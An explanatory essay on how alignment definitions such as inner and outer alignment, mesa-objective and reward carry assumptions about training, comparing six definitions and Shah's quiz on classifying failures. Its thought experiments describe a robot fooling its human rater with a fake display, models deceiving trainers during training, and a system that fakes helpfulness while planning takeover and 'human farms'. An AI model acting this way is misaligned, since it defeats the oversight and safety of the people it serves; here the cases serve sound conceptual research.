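# How definitions in AI alignment carry assumptions about training: inner and outer alignment, reward, and the steering of research

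## What it means for a definition to assume a theory

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. Some of its terms describe things anyone could check by watching, such as whether a program crashed or a robot reached the door. Other terms have theory-laden definitions, which means they can apply to a system only if a particular theory about it is at least roughly true. In alignment, that theory is usually about training, the process that turns an untrained network into a working model.

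The definition of "inner alignment" assumes that a trained model has an objective of its own. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) used the term for a match between the objective by which the training process scores a model and the objective by which the trained model itself picks among its possible outputs. If a model has no objective of its own, it is neither inner aligned nor inner misaligned. Hubinger and colleagues called the model's own objective the mesa-objective, acknowledged that "there need not always be" one, and treated the conditions under which training produces one as a question for research.

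### What training does

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Programmers choose the shape of the formula and the procedure that adjusts the numbers, but nobody sets the numbers by hand. The procedure computes the adjustments from a loss function, which is a formula that scores the model's outputs during training. For a language model, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word (or piece of a word) that actually came next in some text. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69, and a probability of 1 gives zero.

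Gradient descent is the usual way of lowering the loss. It works out, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter rose by a tiny amount, and then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that brings the loss down. In symbols:

θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the list of slopes and η for the size of the step. Training repeats the step many times on different examples. The rule has no term for a goal inside the network, so whether the finished network has one depends on what those steps happened to produce.

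In reinforcement learning, the model acts, and the training procedure assigns its behaviour a number, called the reward, that depends on how the action turns out. The procedure uses the reward to change the policy, which is the trained system seen as a rule that turns observations into probabilities of actions. Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example of an agent in a maze. The training program records a reward of 1 when the agent reaches a door and 0 otherwise, and the procedure then changes the parameters so that the moves in successful runs become more probable. In the standard setup, the reward goes to the procedure that updates the agent, and the agent need not observe it.

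Deployment is the period after training, when people use the model, usually with its parameters fixed. Conditions in deployment may differ from those in training. Suppose that in the training mazes every door was red and nothing else was. Then "1 for reaching a door" and "1 for reaching something red" gave the same number on every run, so no one can tell them apart from the training record. If the agent is then placed in a maze where the doors are blue and some other objects are red, it may go to a blue door or to a red object.

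Saying that an agent that goes to the red object has learned the objective of reaching red things assumes more than its behaviour shows. The agent might have no objective, only a few habits, such as turning towards the brightest patch of colour and, failing that, keeping to the left-hand wall. In most mazes the two kinds of agent would behave alike. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well, and they stress that this is a fact about its internal structure. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. We therefore cannot tell whether the term "mesa-objective" applies to an agent just by counting the doors it reaches.

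### Theory in observation

Philosophers of science have argued about this kind of dependence since the 1950s, mostly in relation to observation. N. R. Hanson wrote in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958) that seeing is "a 'theory-laden' undertaking", because what people already know about a thing shapes their observation of it. Lund, in *Can Frames Solve the Problem of Theory-Laden Observation?*, credits Hanson with the then rather novel thesis that concepts are essential to scientific practice and discovery, and with decisively influencing Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn brought the idea to a much wider public in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), where he wrote that what people see depends both on what they look at and on what earlier experience has taught them to see. *Disambiguating the Theory-Dependence of Observation thesis (TDOT)* (2011) calls Hanson's version of the idea rather vague and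 finds that Kuhn's version remained vague.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) gives a clearer example, that of a thermometer. An investigator who takes a reading as evidence of a patient's temperature relies on claims about how thermometers behave. If those claims are false, the reading is weaker evidence, even if she has never thought about them. Without such claims, she could not interpret the recorded number as a temperature at all. All observational evidence depends on theory in this sense. The entry reports that recent philosophers see little harm in this dependence, provided that the assumptions are correct.

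Testing a theory becomes circular when the observation used as evidence already assumes that theory. Kosso (1998), in *Observation*, points out that the theory behind an observation can be independent of the theory under test, and that this independence can break the circle. In the maze example, a researcher who wants to know whether the agent has an objective cannot use the report "it pursued red things" as evidence, because "pursued" already assumes that it has one. The report "it stopped at a red object in most of the test mazes" also depends on theories, about colour and counting, but not on any theory about objectives. Someone who thinks the agent is a bundle of habits can accept this report and argue from it.

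### Two false names for one gas

A false theory behind a word does not always make the word useless, and one case from the history of chemistry gives evidence both for and against keeping such words. In the 1770s Joseph Priestley heated a red powder, calx of mercury, in a closed vessel and collected the gas that came off. Candles flared in it, and mice lived longer in it than in common air. He first took it for nitrous oxide, which he already knew, but by 1775 he had another explanation. Many chemists of the time thought that burning bodies release a substance called phlogiston into the surrounding air. According to *Chemical Revolution*, Priestley named the gas "dephlogisticated air" because it supported burning so well that it seemed to let bodies release more phlogiston than common air did. He regarded it as a modification of common air. Phlogiston does not exist, and chemists gave up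 the name along with the theory.

Antoine Lavoisier identified the gas as a distinct substance in experiments between 1775 and 1779. He named it oxygen, from Greek words for "acid-former", because he believed it was what makes acids acidic. That was wrong as well, and Priestley had isolated a counterexample. *Elements and Atoms* lists among his discoveries a "marine acid air", which is hydrogen chloride. This gas contains no oxygen, but it makes a strong acid when dissolved in water. Chemists still kept the word "oxygen", and it still refers to the gas in Priestley's vessel.

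Both theories were false, so their falsity cannot explain why only one name survived. "Oxygen" survived partly because Lavoisier's side won and wrote the textbooks, and partly because chemists could keep using the word after they stopped believing in the acid principle. They could produce the gas from mercury calx, weigh it, and combine it with hydrogen to make water without holding any view about acids. The word became a label for whatever behaved in these ways. Later chemists defined it by the structure of the atom, and few people who use it now think of its Greek roots. "Dephlogisticated air" picked out the same gas and could in principle have become a label too, but it was still easy to read as a description. Priestley also had a "dephlogisticated nitrous air", and anyone who used such a name repeated the claim that something had left the air.

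A name can be loaded even when the definition is not. "Oxygen" is a loaded name, but its present definition does not mention acids. If chemists had insisted on defining oxygen as the constituent that makes every acid acid, nothing would have met the definition, and they would have had to change it or conclude that there was no oxygen. They did conclude that there was no phlogiston, because only its definition (what bodies give off when they burn) fixed what the word referred to. A critic who calls an alignment term misleading therefore has to show either that its definition needs a false theory or that people draw conclusions from the word that the definition does not support.

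### Four things a definition can assume

The simplest assumption is that the thing defined exists. The term "mesa-objective", for example, applies only if a model searches among options by some internal standard. Evidence of such a search would have to come from inside the network, or from behaviour that habits could not easily produce.

A definition may also assume that a problem divides at a given place. Hubinger and colleagues divide alignment at the loss function. A bad loss function is one problem (outer alignment), and a model whose objective departs from the loss is another (inner alignment). This definition assumes that the two problems are really separate, so that different people would classify the same failure the same way, and fixing one problem would leave the other largely unchanged.

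A definition that refers to a match or a gap between two things assumes that they are of the same kind and can be compared. This holds in the maze, where "reach a door" and "reach something red" are both rules that score the end of a run as 1 or 0. It is much less clear for a language model, where the loss is the logarithm of a probability that the model gave to a piece of text, while a goal such as helping the user concerns people and events. Experiments alone cannot determine what it would mean for the two to be equal, because somebody first has to specify a common scale for comparing them.

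The remaining assumption is about cause. People in the field often say that training "incentivizes" a model to do something. A bonus at work motivates an employee who knows about it and wants it. But in the maze, the reward arrives after the behaviour and changes the agent's parameters, and the agent need not know that the reward exists. For this reason, *Dreams of AI alignment*, by the alignment researcher Alex Turner, lists the phrase among suggestive names. Defining reward as the thing an agent seeks would turn what the phrase suggests into a condition for counting as reward. The way to test a causal assumption is to intervene, for instance by changing what a model knows about its reward while leaving the reward itself unchanged.

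These assumptions can hold or fail separately. A model might have a definite objective that nobody can compare with its loss, or it might seek reward even if its failures can't be sharply divided into inner and outer ones.

A definition that assumes almost nothing about how a system works can fit every object, but then it doesn't help safety researchers predict what any of them will do next. The "behavioral objective" of Hubinger and colleagues is close to such a definition. It is roughly the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimize, and arguably everything has one. A bottle cap's is to behave exactly as a bottle cap behaves. "Mesa-objective" is a riskier term, because a model may not have one, but it is more useful, because if a model does, there is reason to expect its behaviour in new situations to follow it.

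### McDermott's renaming test

Computer scientists recognized the problem of loaded names long before alignment was a field. A program runs the same way whatever names programmers give its parts. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott attacked the use of names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", which he called "wishful mnemonics". The paper ridicules them as one of three bad habits among AI researchers, and Ireson-Paine, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, notes that McDermott admitted to having these habits himself.

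McDermott thought it was liberating to name a part by its purpose in ordinary programming, where the programmer already understands the task and only has to choose a convenient way to carry it out. But nobody has written an "understanding" program before, and its programmer still has to establish whether a given loop of code understands anything. Calling the loop UNDERSTAND begs the question, and McDermott thought the person most likely to be misled was the programmer. He advised calling it G0034 and then trying to convince oneself or anyone else that G0034 does some part of understanding. In the longer extract that Turner reprints, McDermott also allows a name that describes what the code does, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. That name lets people see and attack the theory that to understand something is to find intersections in a network of nodes.

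McDermott did the same with statements. AI programs of the period stored facts as links between labelled nodes, so "happiness is a state of mind" became IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). Changing the second label to G1073 gives IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott thought looked "much more dubious". The essay *Truly Part of You* replaces every English word with a random symbol. Readers can't tell from the result, G1071(G1072, G1073), whether the program is about happiness or hamburgers, because all the meaning came from their knowledge of English.

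The test can be applied to "reward" by renaming it G7. G7 is a number that a procedure assigns to behaviour and uses to change the policy so that behaviour with a high G7 becomes more probable. We can infer from this that training will tend to produce policies that score well on G7 in situations like those of training, but not that the trained model has any notion of G7 or would go out of its way to get more of it. Either of these claims may still be true, but believing them now requires an argument about what training does to networks, because "G7" lacks the pleasant associations of "reward".

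The renaming test reveals assumptions that people bring in through a word, but not the conditions in the definition itself. Oxygen passes easily, because candles still flare in the gas when it is called G1. The result is harder to interpret for "mesa-objective". Renamed G2, it is still defined as the criterion that a model uses when it searches among possible outputs, so the definition still requires the model to search. To find such conditions, one has to ask what must be true of a thing before the definition can apply to it.

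Researchers still name benchmarks after the skills they hope to test, and Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, extended McDermott's complaint to this practice. When programs beat the human score on a dataset with "Reading Comprehension" in its title, the press reported that computers were "getting better than humans at reading", though the test covered only a narrow version of the skill and often rewarded shortcuts. Mitchell argues that even if experts know such words are shorthand, the words can mislead the public and shape how the experts themselves think without their noticing. The headlines are good evidence of the effect on the public. For the effect on experts, she offers quotations, such as a remark by AlphaGo's lead researcher on when the Go program "thought it would win". These show how researchers talked, but they cannot show that the talk changed what researchers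 believed or built.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defended the use of loaded words. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) argues that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine, if done conservatively, and sometimes necessary to express what we know about its state. McCarthy proposed "definitions relative to an approximate theory", which are very close to theory-laden definitions that state their theory. He thought such ascription was most straightforward for machines of known structure, like thermostats, and most useful for things whose structure we know very incompletely. Trained networks are a good example of things we understand this incompletely. A ban on such words would therefore hinder researchers most when they study systems like these, where the words are also hardest to check.

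### Framework lock-in

A single misleading word is fairly easy to replace, but a set of concepts that people use together is harder to replace because courses, research agendas and long-running arguments come to depend on it. Framework lock-in is the persistence of a set of concepts because of this dependence, whether or not anyone has tested its assumptions.

The "because" makes this a causal claim, and a term's survival is not enough to prove it. "Oxygen" has survived for more than two centuries because it is useful. Phlogiston is more instructive, since Lavoisier saw a counterexample to the theory where Priestley saw a puzzle it had solved. Priestley defended phlogiston to the end of his life, but most chemists had adopted the new system by about the end of the eighteenth century. The stubbornness of particular people, however eminent, is therefore poor evidence that a field is locked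 in to a framework.

Better evidence that a vocabulary steers research would be that researchers kept using its concepts in the same way, and for the same conclusions, after a test went against an assumption behind them. A comparison between groups would also help. If two groups with similar aims and access to the same results use different vocabularies and then choose different experiments, the vocabulary may be steering them, though one would first have to rule out differences in training, money and temperament. The fact that many people took up a question that makes sense only if some untested assumption holds is weaker evidence, because they may have had good reason to. For example, work on what to do if models turn out to have objectives of their own can be worth starting before anybody knows whether they will. A researcher's feeling that a word led them astray is weaker still, since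 it concerns one person and relies on memory.

Some findings would count against lock-in. Researchers might narrow a definition when they find problems with it, or stop using it for cases it does not fit. Their main arguments might also hold when restated in plainer terms, which would mean the old vocabulary was at worst an inconvenience.

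## Inner and outer alignment, and what each definition assumes

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers gave "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" at least six definitions. Evan Hubinger, first author of the paper that introduced the terms, wrote four of them, one with his co-authors. All six distinguish between deciding what to train a model for and getting a model that turns out that way. They differ in what kind of thing they place on each side of that distinction, so one definition can cover a trained model that another excludes.

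### A robot, a coin and an observer

*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (Turner, 2022) describes a case useful for testing all of these definitions. A robot learns by reinforcement learning to solve mazes, each with a gold coin at the end. A person watches through one-way glass and presses a reward button if the robot seems to have reached the coin by honestly solving the maze. The training mazes contain no other metal disks, but after training the robot may meet silver coins. It may also learn to replace the window with a convincing display of itself touching gold while it actually touches a silver coin.

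At least three rules fit the observer's button presses in training:

| Run | Gold rule: did the robot reach a gold coin? | Metal rule: did it touch a metal disk? | Button rule: does the observer press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful training run | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Failed training run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Silver coin in plain view | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Silver coin behind a fake display | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rules come apart only over silver coins and the display, which the robot never met in training.

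### The 2019 definition: a gap between objectives

Hubinger and colleagues treat the training algorithm as an optimizer because it searches through possible parameters for ones that score well. They call it the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. In reinforcement learning, the base objective is usually the expected return, the average total reward that a policy collects. A trained model is a mesa-optimizer if it runs a search of its own, and the objective of that search is its mesa-objective.

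Outer alignment then means "aligning the specified loss function with the intended goal", and inner alignment means "aligning the mesa-objective of a mesa-optimizer with the specified loss function". "Inner" refers to a mismatch within the machine learning system, and "outer" to one between the system and the people outside it. Hubinger and colleagues hoped to replace an older term, "optimization daemons", partly because of its anthropomorphic connotations.

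Outer alignment applies only if the loss function expresses something that can match or conflict with a goal. This is easy to accept for the maze in the 2019 paper, because the reward was a written rule, "1 for reaching a door", that gave a value for every possible maze. The person behind the glass wrote no such rule. Training used a finite list of button presses, so somebody has to decide how the list would continue.

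If we take the base objective to be the button rule, a robot that searches for gold coins and would never tamper with the glass has an inner alignment problem. Its objective departs from the base objective as soon as a display is available, even though it does what its designers hoped. If we take the base objective to be the gold rule, the same robot with the same training history is both inner and outer aligned, and the observer's gullibility counts as a fault in the equipment that delivers the reward.

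Inner alignment also requires the robot to have an objective, so Hubinger and colleagues allow that preventing mesa-optimizers might make it unnecessary to solve the inner problem. When a model does search, they assume that the search gives it a coherent objective. In a footnote, they call this assumption reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherence. A robot might plan routes to gold in wide mazes and to the exit in narrow ones. It would search in every maze but have no single objective to compare with the reward.

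### The 2020 definition: models that score perfectly

By 2020, Hubinger thought that calling a loss "aligned" with a goal was not well defined. If U is a number that measures how well an outcome serves the goal, the strictest match would be a loss of −aU + b, where a > 0. A lower loss would then always mean an outcome that serves the goal better. Nobody knows how to write such a loss for a goal like "help people".

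In a comment that Turner quotes, Hubinger instead defines an objective function as outer aligned if all models optimal under it "in the limit of perfect optimization and unlimited data" are aligned. In symbols, let L(M) be the loss of model M in that limit and L* the lowest loss that any model can reach. The loss function is outer aligned if every M with L(M) = L* is aligned. This avoids one difficulty of the 2019 wording, which required putting a formula and a human purpose on a common scale. Now we only have to imagine the best-scoring models and ask whether people would be content with them.

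*Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) places inner and outer alignment in a larger set of definitions. An agent is "impact aligned" if it takes no actions that people would judge bad or catastrophic. It is "intent aligned" if the best possible policy for the objective its behaviour displays would be impact aligned, so an intent-aligned agent can still take harmful actions by mistake. An objective function is outer aligned if all the models that are optimal for it are intent aligned. A mesa-optimizer is inner aligned if the best policy for its mesa-objective is "impact aligned with the base objective".

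That last phrase stretches the earlier definition. People can judge an action bad, but a base objective only returns numbers, so someone has to decide how low a number counts as bad. However, the two objectives no longer have to be equal. A gold-seeking robot earns the button press in every ordinary maze, so it might count as inner aligned with the button rule, though it would not under the stricter 2019 wording.

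The 2020 post also limits inner alignment to mesa-optimizers. For other models, Hubinger uses "objective robustness", which requires the objective a model displays to stay in line with the base objective in new situations. A robot made of habits can have objective robustness without being inner aligned. Outer alignment and objective robustness together give intent alignment, and adding competence in new situations gives impact alignment. Even so, people went on using "inner alignment" more widely, and Hubinger acknowledged in 2020 that he was among those who had applied the terms to models that aren't optimizers.

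### Why "unlimited data" is unclear in reinforcement learning

In ordinary supervised learning, a model learns to give the right answer to each example in a set. The examples come from a source that does not depend on the model, such as a store of labelled photographs. As we draw more examples from that source, the average loss settles towards a fixed value. So "the limit of unlimited data" has a fairly clear meaning once we know the source.

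A reinforcement learning agent produces its own data by acting. The probability of a whole run τ is

p_π(τ) = p(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × p(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

The situations the agent passes through are s₀, s₁ and so on, its actions are a₀, a₁ and so on, and π is its policy. The terms p(s₁|s₀,a₀) and p(s₂|s₁,a₁) describe how the world responds to the agent's actions, and the terms with π describe how the agent chooses them. When training changes π, it also changes which runs are available for later training. An action with zero probability under the policy never appears, however long training continues.

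Suppose the mazes now contain a fork, with gold on the left and silver on the right, and the robot trains in batches of 100 runs. It turns right half the time in the first batch, and because the observer rewards only gold, the update after each batch halves the chance of a right turn. The expected number of visits to silver is 50 in the first batch, 25 in the second and 12.5 in the third. The expected total never passes 100, so the robot gets only a limited amount of data about silver coins even if training never ends. With different early luck, it would have seen a different mixture of coins.

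Turner illustrates the difficulty with a person who likes candy and refuses to see dentists. If that person also refuses to change in any way that would lead them to one, they never collect reward data from a dentist visit. Turner objects to reading unlimited data as trying every action in every situation, because the real world is not "ergodic" (an agent cannot always get back to where it was) and the agent cannot observe all of it. A robot that has smashed a glass can't then explore the room with the glass intact. Even if an agent could try everything, the definition would still have to specify in what proportions the different experiences occur.

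Hubinger had seen part of this problem. In a footnote to his 2020 post, he explains that perfect training and infinite data mean optimal loss on every data point the model ever encounters, but that this "gets a bit tricky" for reinforcement learning. He proposes that in that case the model should follow the optimal policy for the actual Markov decision process it experiences. A Markov decision process describes a task mathematically by its possible states, the available actions, the chances of moving from one state to another, and the reward. If these are all fixed, the optimal policy does not depend on how training went, so the problem with the fork disappears.

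The reward, however, now needs a value in every state that matters, including states where nobody is there to give it. The post *prediction can be outer aligned at optimum* reads the footnote as covering everything the model encounters in the real world, including during deployment. Hubinger accepted that reading in a discussion of the definition. He also granted that a reward function might not be well defined over the whole world, and that outer alignment starts to break down as a concept in such cases.

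In the coin example, if the reward is the gold rule everywhere, the optimal robots all go for gold, and the reward is outer aligned as far as coins are concerned. If the reward is the button rule, some optimal robots build displays, and the reward is not outer aligned. The training data fit both rules, so collecting more data of the same kind would not settle which rule the definition refers to.

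### The 2021 definition and Hubinger's concession

In 2021 Hubinger restated both definitions in terms of a training story, his format for setting out a safety argument. A training goal describes how the model the designers want would work internally. A training rationale explains why training should produce that model instead of another. In these definitions, which Turner reprints, outer alignment means choosing a loss or reward function such that a model that optimizes for it would be a desirable training goal. Inner alignment means finding a training rationale under which training will produce that model.

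The wording no longer requires any existing model to have an objective, because it concerns a plan, which can describe a model that nobody has built. For the coin robot, the plan would be to produce a robot that optimizes for button presses. That is undesirable as long as a display can fool the observer, so the outer problem remains unsolved. A team that solved it by making the observer impossible to fool would still need a reason to think that training would produce this robot rather than one that seeks shiny disks. The 2021 version assumes that the designers want a model that optimizes for its own training signal.

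Hubinger himself pointed this out in the same 2021 post, *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* As Turner quotes him, he wrote that the training-story version makes clear what was probably "our biggest mistake in formulating that terminology". The mistake was to presume that every sound plan for alignment must start from an aligned loss function and aim for a model that optimizes for it.

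When a reader asked whether he was abandoning the terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment", Hubinger answered that they were still great terms for the kind of plan they assume, but not general enough for every way of training a model. He gave language models as an example of what the terms don't cover. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned by predicting text. Hubinger said most of the hope for such models is that they will generalize in some better way than by optimizing for predictive accuracy. Turner's essay includes a related observation from his collaborator Quintin Pope. A user could prompt GPT-3 to pick hard examples for its own future training, and its actions would then systematically fail to minimize predictive error. The usual definition counts this as a failure of inner alignment, though it is hard to see why the designers should mind.

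### A goal that the reward "describes"

For the 2022 essay, Hubinger privately gave Turner another version, in which the aim is a model with the same goal that the loss or reward function describes. If the function rewards gold coins, the aim is an agent that cares about gold coins for their own sake. Turner wrote the story of the one-way glass to test this version, as a dialogue between himself and an imagined Hubinger. The real Hubinger called it "a pretty reasonable representation" of his view.

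Here the reward need not withstand clever attacks. If training produces a robot that reliably goes to gold coins and ignores silver ones, the plan has worked, even though the same button presses would also fit a robot that likes metal disks. The possibility of a fake display doesn't undermine the plan either, because nobody wanted the robot to optimize for presses. The imagined Hubinger cautions that designers would probably have to supply more reward data to rule out silver coins, and perhaps to discourage deception during training.

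This version depends on the word "describes". The presses fit gold, metal and a satisfied observer equally well, so they describe gold only because the designers have gold in mind. This makes outer alignment fairly easy to achieve, and Turner calls the definition "pretty lax". The remaining difficulty is inner alignment, which the feedback alone cannot secure because it is the same for all three goals. Achieving it would also depend on the inductive biases of training, the tendencies of a network and its training procedure to settle on some solutions more readily than on others that score just as well.

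### Christiano's two-step plan

In a December 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he uses "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" mostly to describe a two-step strategy. The first step is to develop an objective that captures what humans want "well enough to be getting on with". The second is to build a system that has internalized that objective, or at least does no optimization beyond pursuing it. He said that in general he doesn't think one can look at a system and label one part outer alignment and another inner alignment, and that the division may make no sense for other approaches to alignment.

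Filan asked whether the objective was meant for the system to adopt or for evaluating systems. Christiano replied that "we're sort of equivocating". He said the objective is at first a ranking of systems, or a reward that measures how good a behaviour is. The hope is that the system then adopts the same objective or some reflection of it, which would give an obvious counterpart for evaluating actions.

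A ranking of policies gives a robot a goal for choosing actions only when the ranking can be built up from scores on individual runs or choices. Suppose the designers rank robots by how often they reach gold. Each run scores 1 or 0, the ranking compares averages, and a robot can use the same score to choose a route. But suppose the designers also want the robot to use the left and right corridors equally often, to spread the wear on the floor. They can still rank robots by this standard, since a robot that turns left half the time beats one that always turns left. But neither turn is better on its own, so a robot that sees only the present fork has nothing to maximize. It would need to remember its past turns or choose at random.

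Christiano also requires less than the exact match between the objective and human wishes that the phrase "captures what humans want" suggests. Commenting on a draft of Turner's essay, he clarified that the reward need only correlate with human benefit on the states the system can reach, closely enough that the agent can't predict where the two will differ. A robot that builds a display has predicted such a difference, so its reward doesn't meet this condition.

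When Christiano works on outer alignment by itself, he assumes that each decision carries low stakes. He argued on AXRP that a good reward function is then enough, because the designers can keep retraining the system as it acts. The system may behave badly for a while in a new setting, but those episodes are used to retrain it. The coin robot might collect silver for a week, get no reward for it and stop. Retraining would not fix a robot with a working display, since the observer would keep pressing the button, and it would not help if one early mistake burned down the building. Christiano treats this low-stakes version as a warm-up problem, and he suspects that a final solution will not have separate outer and inner parts.

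He doesn't think that trained networks come with a single objective, either. In the same interview, he described the AI he imagines as a "very fragmented, crazy mind", with many parts that we could understand as beliefs and many that we could understand as optimizing. On this view, designers would have to create a single internalized objective, and the more modest aim is to remove any desires that work against people.

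### Ziegler's two guarantees

Daniel Ziegler, another researcher whose views Turner reports, took his version from Christiano's low-stakes problem. The first of its two guarantees, roughly outer alignment, is that designers can evaluate and grade every possible training situation that the AI can understand. The second, roughly inner alignment, is that the AI makes an at least adequate, non-catastrophic decision in every possible deployment situation.

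Neither guarantee mentions an objective inside the model, so a robot that has only habits can satisfy both. A robot that occasionally picks up a silver coin might too, if that counts as acceptable. The display violates the guarantee about grading, because the robot understands what it has done and the observer does not. Ziegler's version doesn't refer to an objective, but it relies on the phrase "every possible", so somebody has to specify which situations are possible and what counts as adequate in each. Acceptable behavior in every deployment situation would be enough for safety even if nobody had been able to grade the model's training, so grading matters mainly as a way of getting that behavior.

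The six versions answer four questions about training as follows.

| Version | Must the loss or reward express a goal? | Must it have a value outside the actual training runs? | Must the model have one objective? | Must a ranking of behaviour and an agent's goal be comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between objectives (2019) | Yes | Yes, if the match is to hold in new situations | Yes, for inner alignment | Yes |
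| Perfect-scoring models (2020) | No, it only has to pick out the best models | Yes, wherever the model acts | Yes, for inner alignment | Only for inner alignment |
| Training goal and rationale (2021) | Yes, one that a model could optimize for | Yes, wherever the finished model would act | Only if the plan succeeds | Yes |
| Goal that the reward describes (2022) | Yes, though the designers' intention may supply it | No | No, a reliable pull towards gold is enough | Yes, through the description |
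| Christiano's two-step plan | Yes | Yes, on states the system can reach | Only as the aim of step two | Yes |
| Ziegler's two guarantees | No, a grade is enough | Yes, in every possible training situation | No | No |

### The words in later use

Recent writing keeps a similar division but changes what falls on each side. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "goal misspecification" for cases where the goal that a developer or user gives a model is an imperfect proxy for what they intended. In one experiment it cites, systems that received feedback on their answers became better at persuading the people judging them, but not at finding the right answer. The report uses "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where a model learns the wrong general lesson from its training data. Its example is an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved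 the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

This vocabulary does not require the agent to search internally, so it applies more widely than the 2019 definition of inner alignment. It still assumes that the agent has a goal, although a habit of heading for the same spot would explain the experiment equally well.

*Misaligned by Design* (2025) borrows the terms "inner" and "outer" by explicit analogy with the 2019 paper but uses them for different problems. It studies classifiers when some mistakes are worse than others, and treats a classifier as if it worked in two stages. For example, a program that reads medical scans first estimates the probability that a patient is ill, then turns the estimate into a verdict, which should lean towards "ill" if missing a disease is the worse error. The inner problem concerns the step from probabilities to verdicts, and the outer problem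 concerns how the network learns the probabilities from the scans. Under the 2019 meanings, the outer problem would concern the choice of loss function.

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as a single gap between the true objective and the proxy used for learning, which resembles outer alignment in the 2019 sense. It then proposes to reduce alignment to generalization, or how a model behaves beyond the examples it learned from. The same problem therefore includes questions that the 2019 paper would have classed as inner alignment. All three works describe important training failures without depending on the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer.

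### The case for the split

Defenders of the split argue that choosing a target and hitting it are different tasks, and that people who treat them as one will overlook one of them. On a February 2021 episode of AXRP, Hubinger called it "really important" to distinguish the loss function used in training from the objective the model learns to follow. Without that distinction, a designer might overlook that a model can learn the wrong objective from the right reward. The agent trained among red doors could still learn to seek red things, even though its reward was exactly what the programmers wanted. This argument assumes only that what the model learns can differ from what training rewards, so it applies to a robot made of habits as well as to a mesa-optimizer.

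Turner's essay contains a longer defence, spoken by an imaginary supporter of outer alignment. The supporter argues that the split lets designers consider what they want the agent to care about separately from how to get it to care. Designers also have far more direct control over a reward function than over what a network learns, so the supporter thinks it seems sensible to put as much of the specification as possible in the reward function. The supporter adds that one imperfect reward can still be better than another if it is harder to game. Turner wrote this defence to answer it, so it is weaker evidence of what supporters believe than their own statements, though working researchers do use these arguments.

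Hubinger has given a practical reason for studying loss functions in isolation: they outlast the networks trained on them. Someone who set out years ago to "train an image classifier" would have benefited from every later advance in the field, while someone committed to one plain type of network would soon have fallen behind. Work on a good loss might keep its value in the same way. The argument doesn't depend on whether any model has an objective, but it assumes that a loss that is good with today's networks will still be good with very different ones.

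The defenders can also use the uncertainty over what the reward expresses. If someone insists that the coin robot will want what it was trained to want, a defender can ask whether that is the gold, metal or button rule, and why it could not just as well have been one of the others. Whichever rule the person names, another fits the training record equally well, so the classic worry about inner alignment remains.

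The split between inner and outer alignment works best in a game like chess, where the reward has no counterpart to the observer behind the glass. Turner agrees that rewarding wins is fine there. The whole board is visible, the rules define a win exactly, and a program can check for one in any position, including positions that never came up in training.

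## Whether failures can be sorted into inner and outer

Researchers also label a system's harmful failures "inner" or "outer", according to which kind of misalignment caused them. For the labels to work, people who know the same facts about a failure should give it the same label, and learning more facts should not lead them to contradict themselves. In January 2023 the alignment researcher Rohin Shah published a quiz that suggests researchers' quick judgements don't meet this standard.

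### Shah's quiz

A team trains an AI system to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, based on conversations in which people explain what they want. Human programmers check whether each change is useful, and if it is, they merge it and the system gets a reward. The programmers judge every pull request correctly throughout training. After deployment, the system builds human farms, where it forces people to spend all day merging changes that only add useless print statements.

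In a longer version of the story, the system noticed that it was being trained. It wrote useful pull requests to trick the humans into thinking it was helpful, while it was already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

Shah had presented both versions to a group of more than ten full-time alignment researchers a few months earlier. A majority thought the short version was outer misalignment, and almost everyone thought the long version was inner misalignment. But the long version only adds information to the short one. If the added facts make the failure clearly inner, someone who doesn't know them should call it either inner or ambiguous.

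The answers are consistent if "outer" meant "most probably outer". Someone who believes that bad rewards, not deception, were to blame in nine out of ten cases fitting the short version can answer "outer" to that version and "inner" to the long one. One commenter said he had thought about it roughly this way. Shah replied that he would be surprised if more than one person in his group had that view. He speculated that people were responding to cues in the wording, since the short version describes only the training process and the long version describes the model's reasoning.

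The group was small, and Shah did not give exact counts. He also reported that people changed their minds quickly once they discussed the question, and he was much less confident that researchers are confused when they have time to think. The quiz is therefore decent evidence that people don't share a rule for applying "inner" and "outer" on sight, but it doesn't show whether a careful person could find a good rule.

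### Sorting by objective, by generalization and by cause

Shah considered three ways to sort failures into inner and outer. One compares the ideal objective the designers have in mind, the design objective they use to build the system, and the objective revealed by the system's behaviour. Outer misalignment is a gap between the ideal and design objectives, and inner misalignment is a gap between the design and revealed objectives.

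To sort the farms by this rule, we need to know the design objective. If it was "how well the pull request implements the feature, as a programmer judges it", the useless print statements score badly and the failure is inner. If it was "the probability that a programmer merges the pull request", the farms score very well and the failure is outer. Both descriptions fit every reward the system received. Choosing between them means deciding what reward the programmers "would have" given on a farm, and there are several ways to imagine that.

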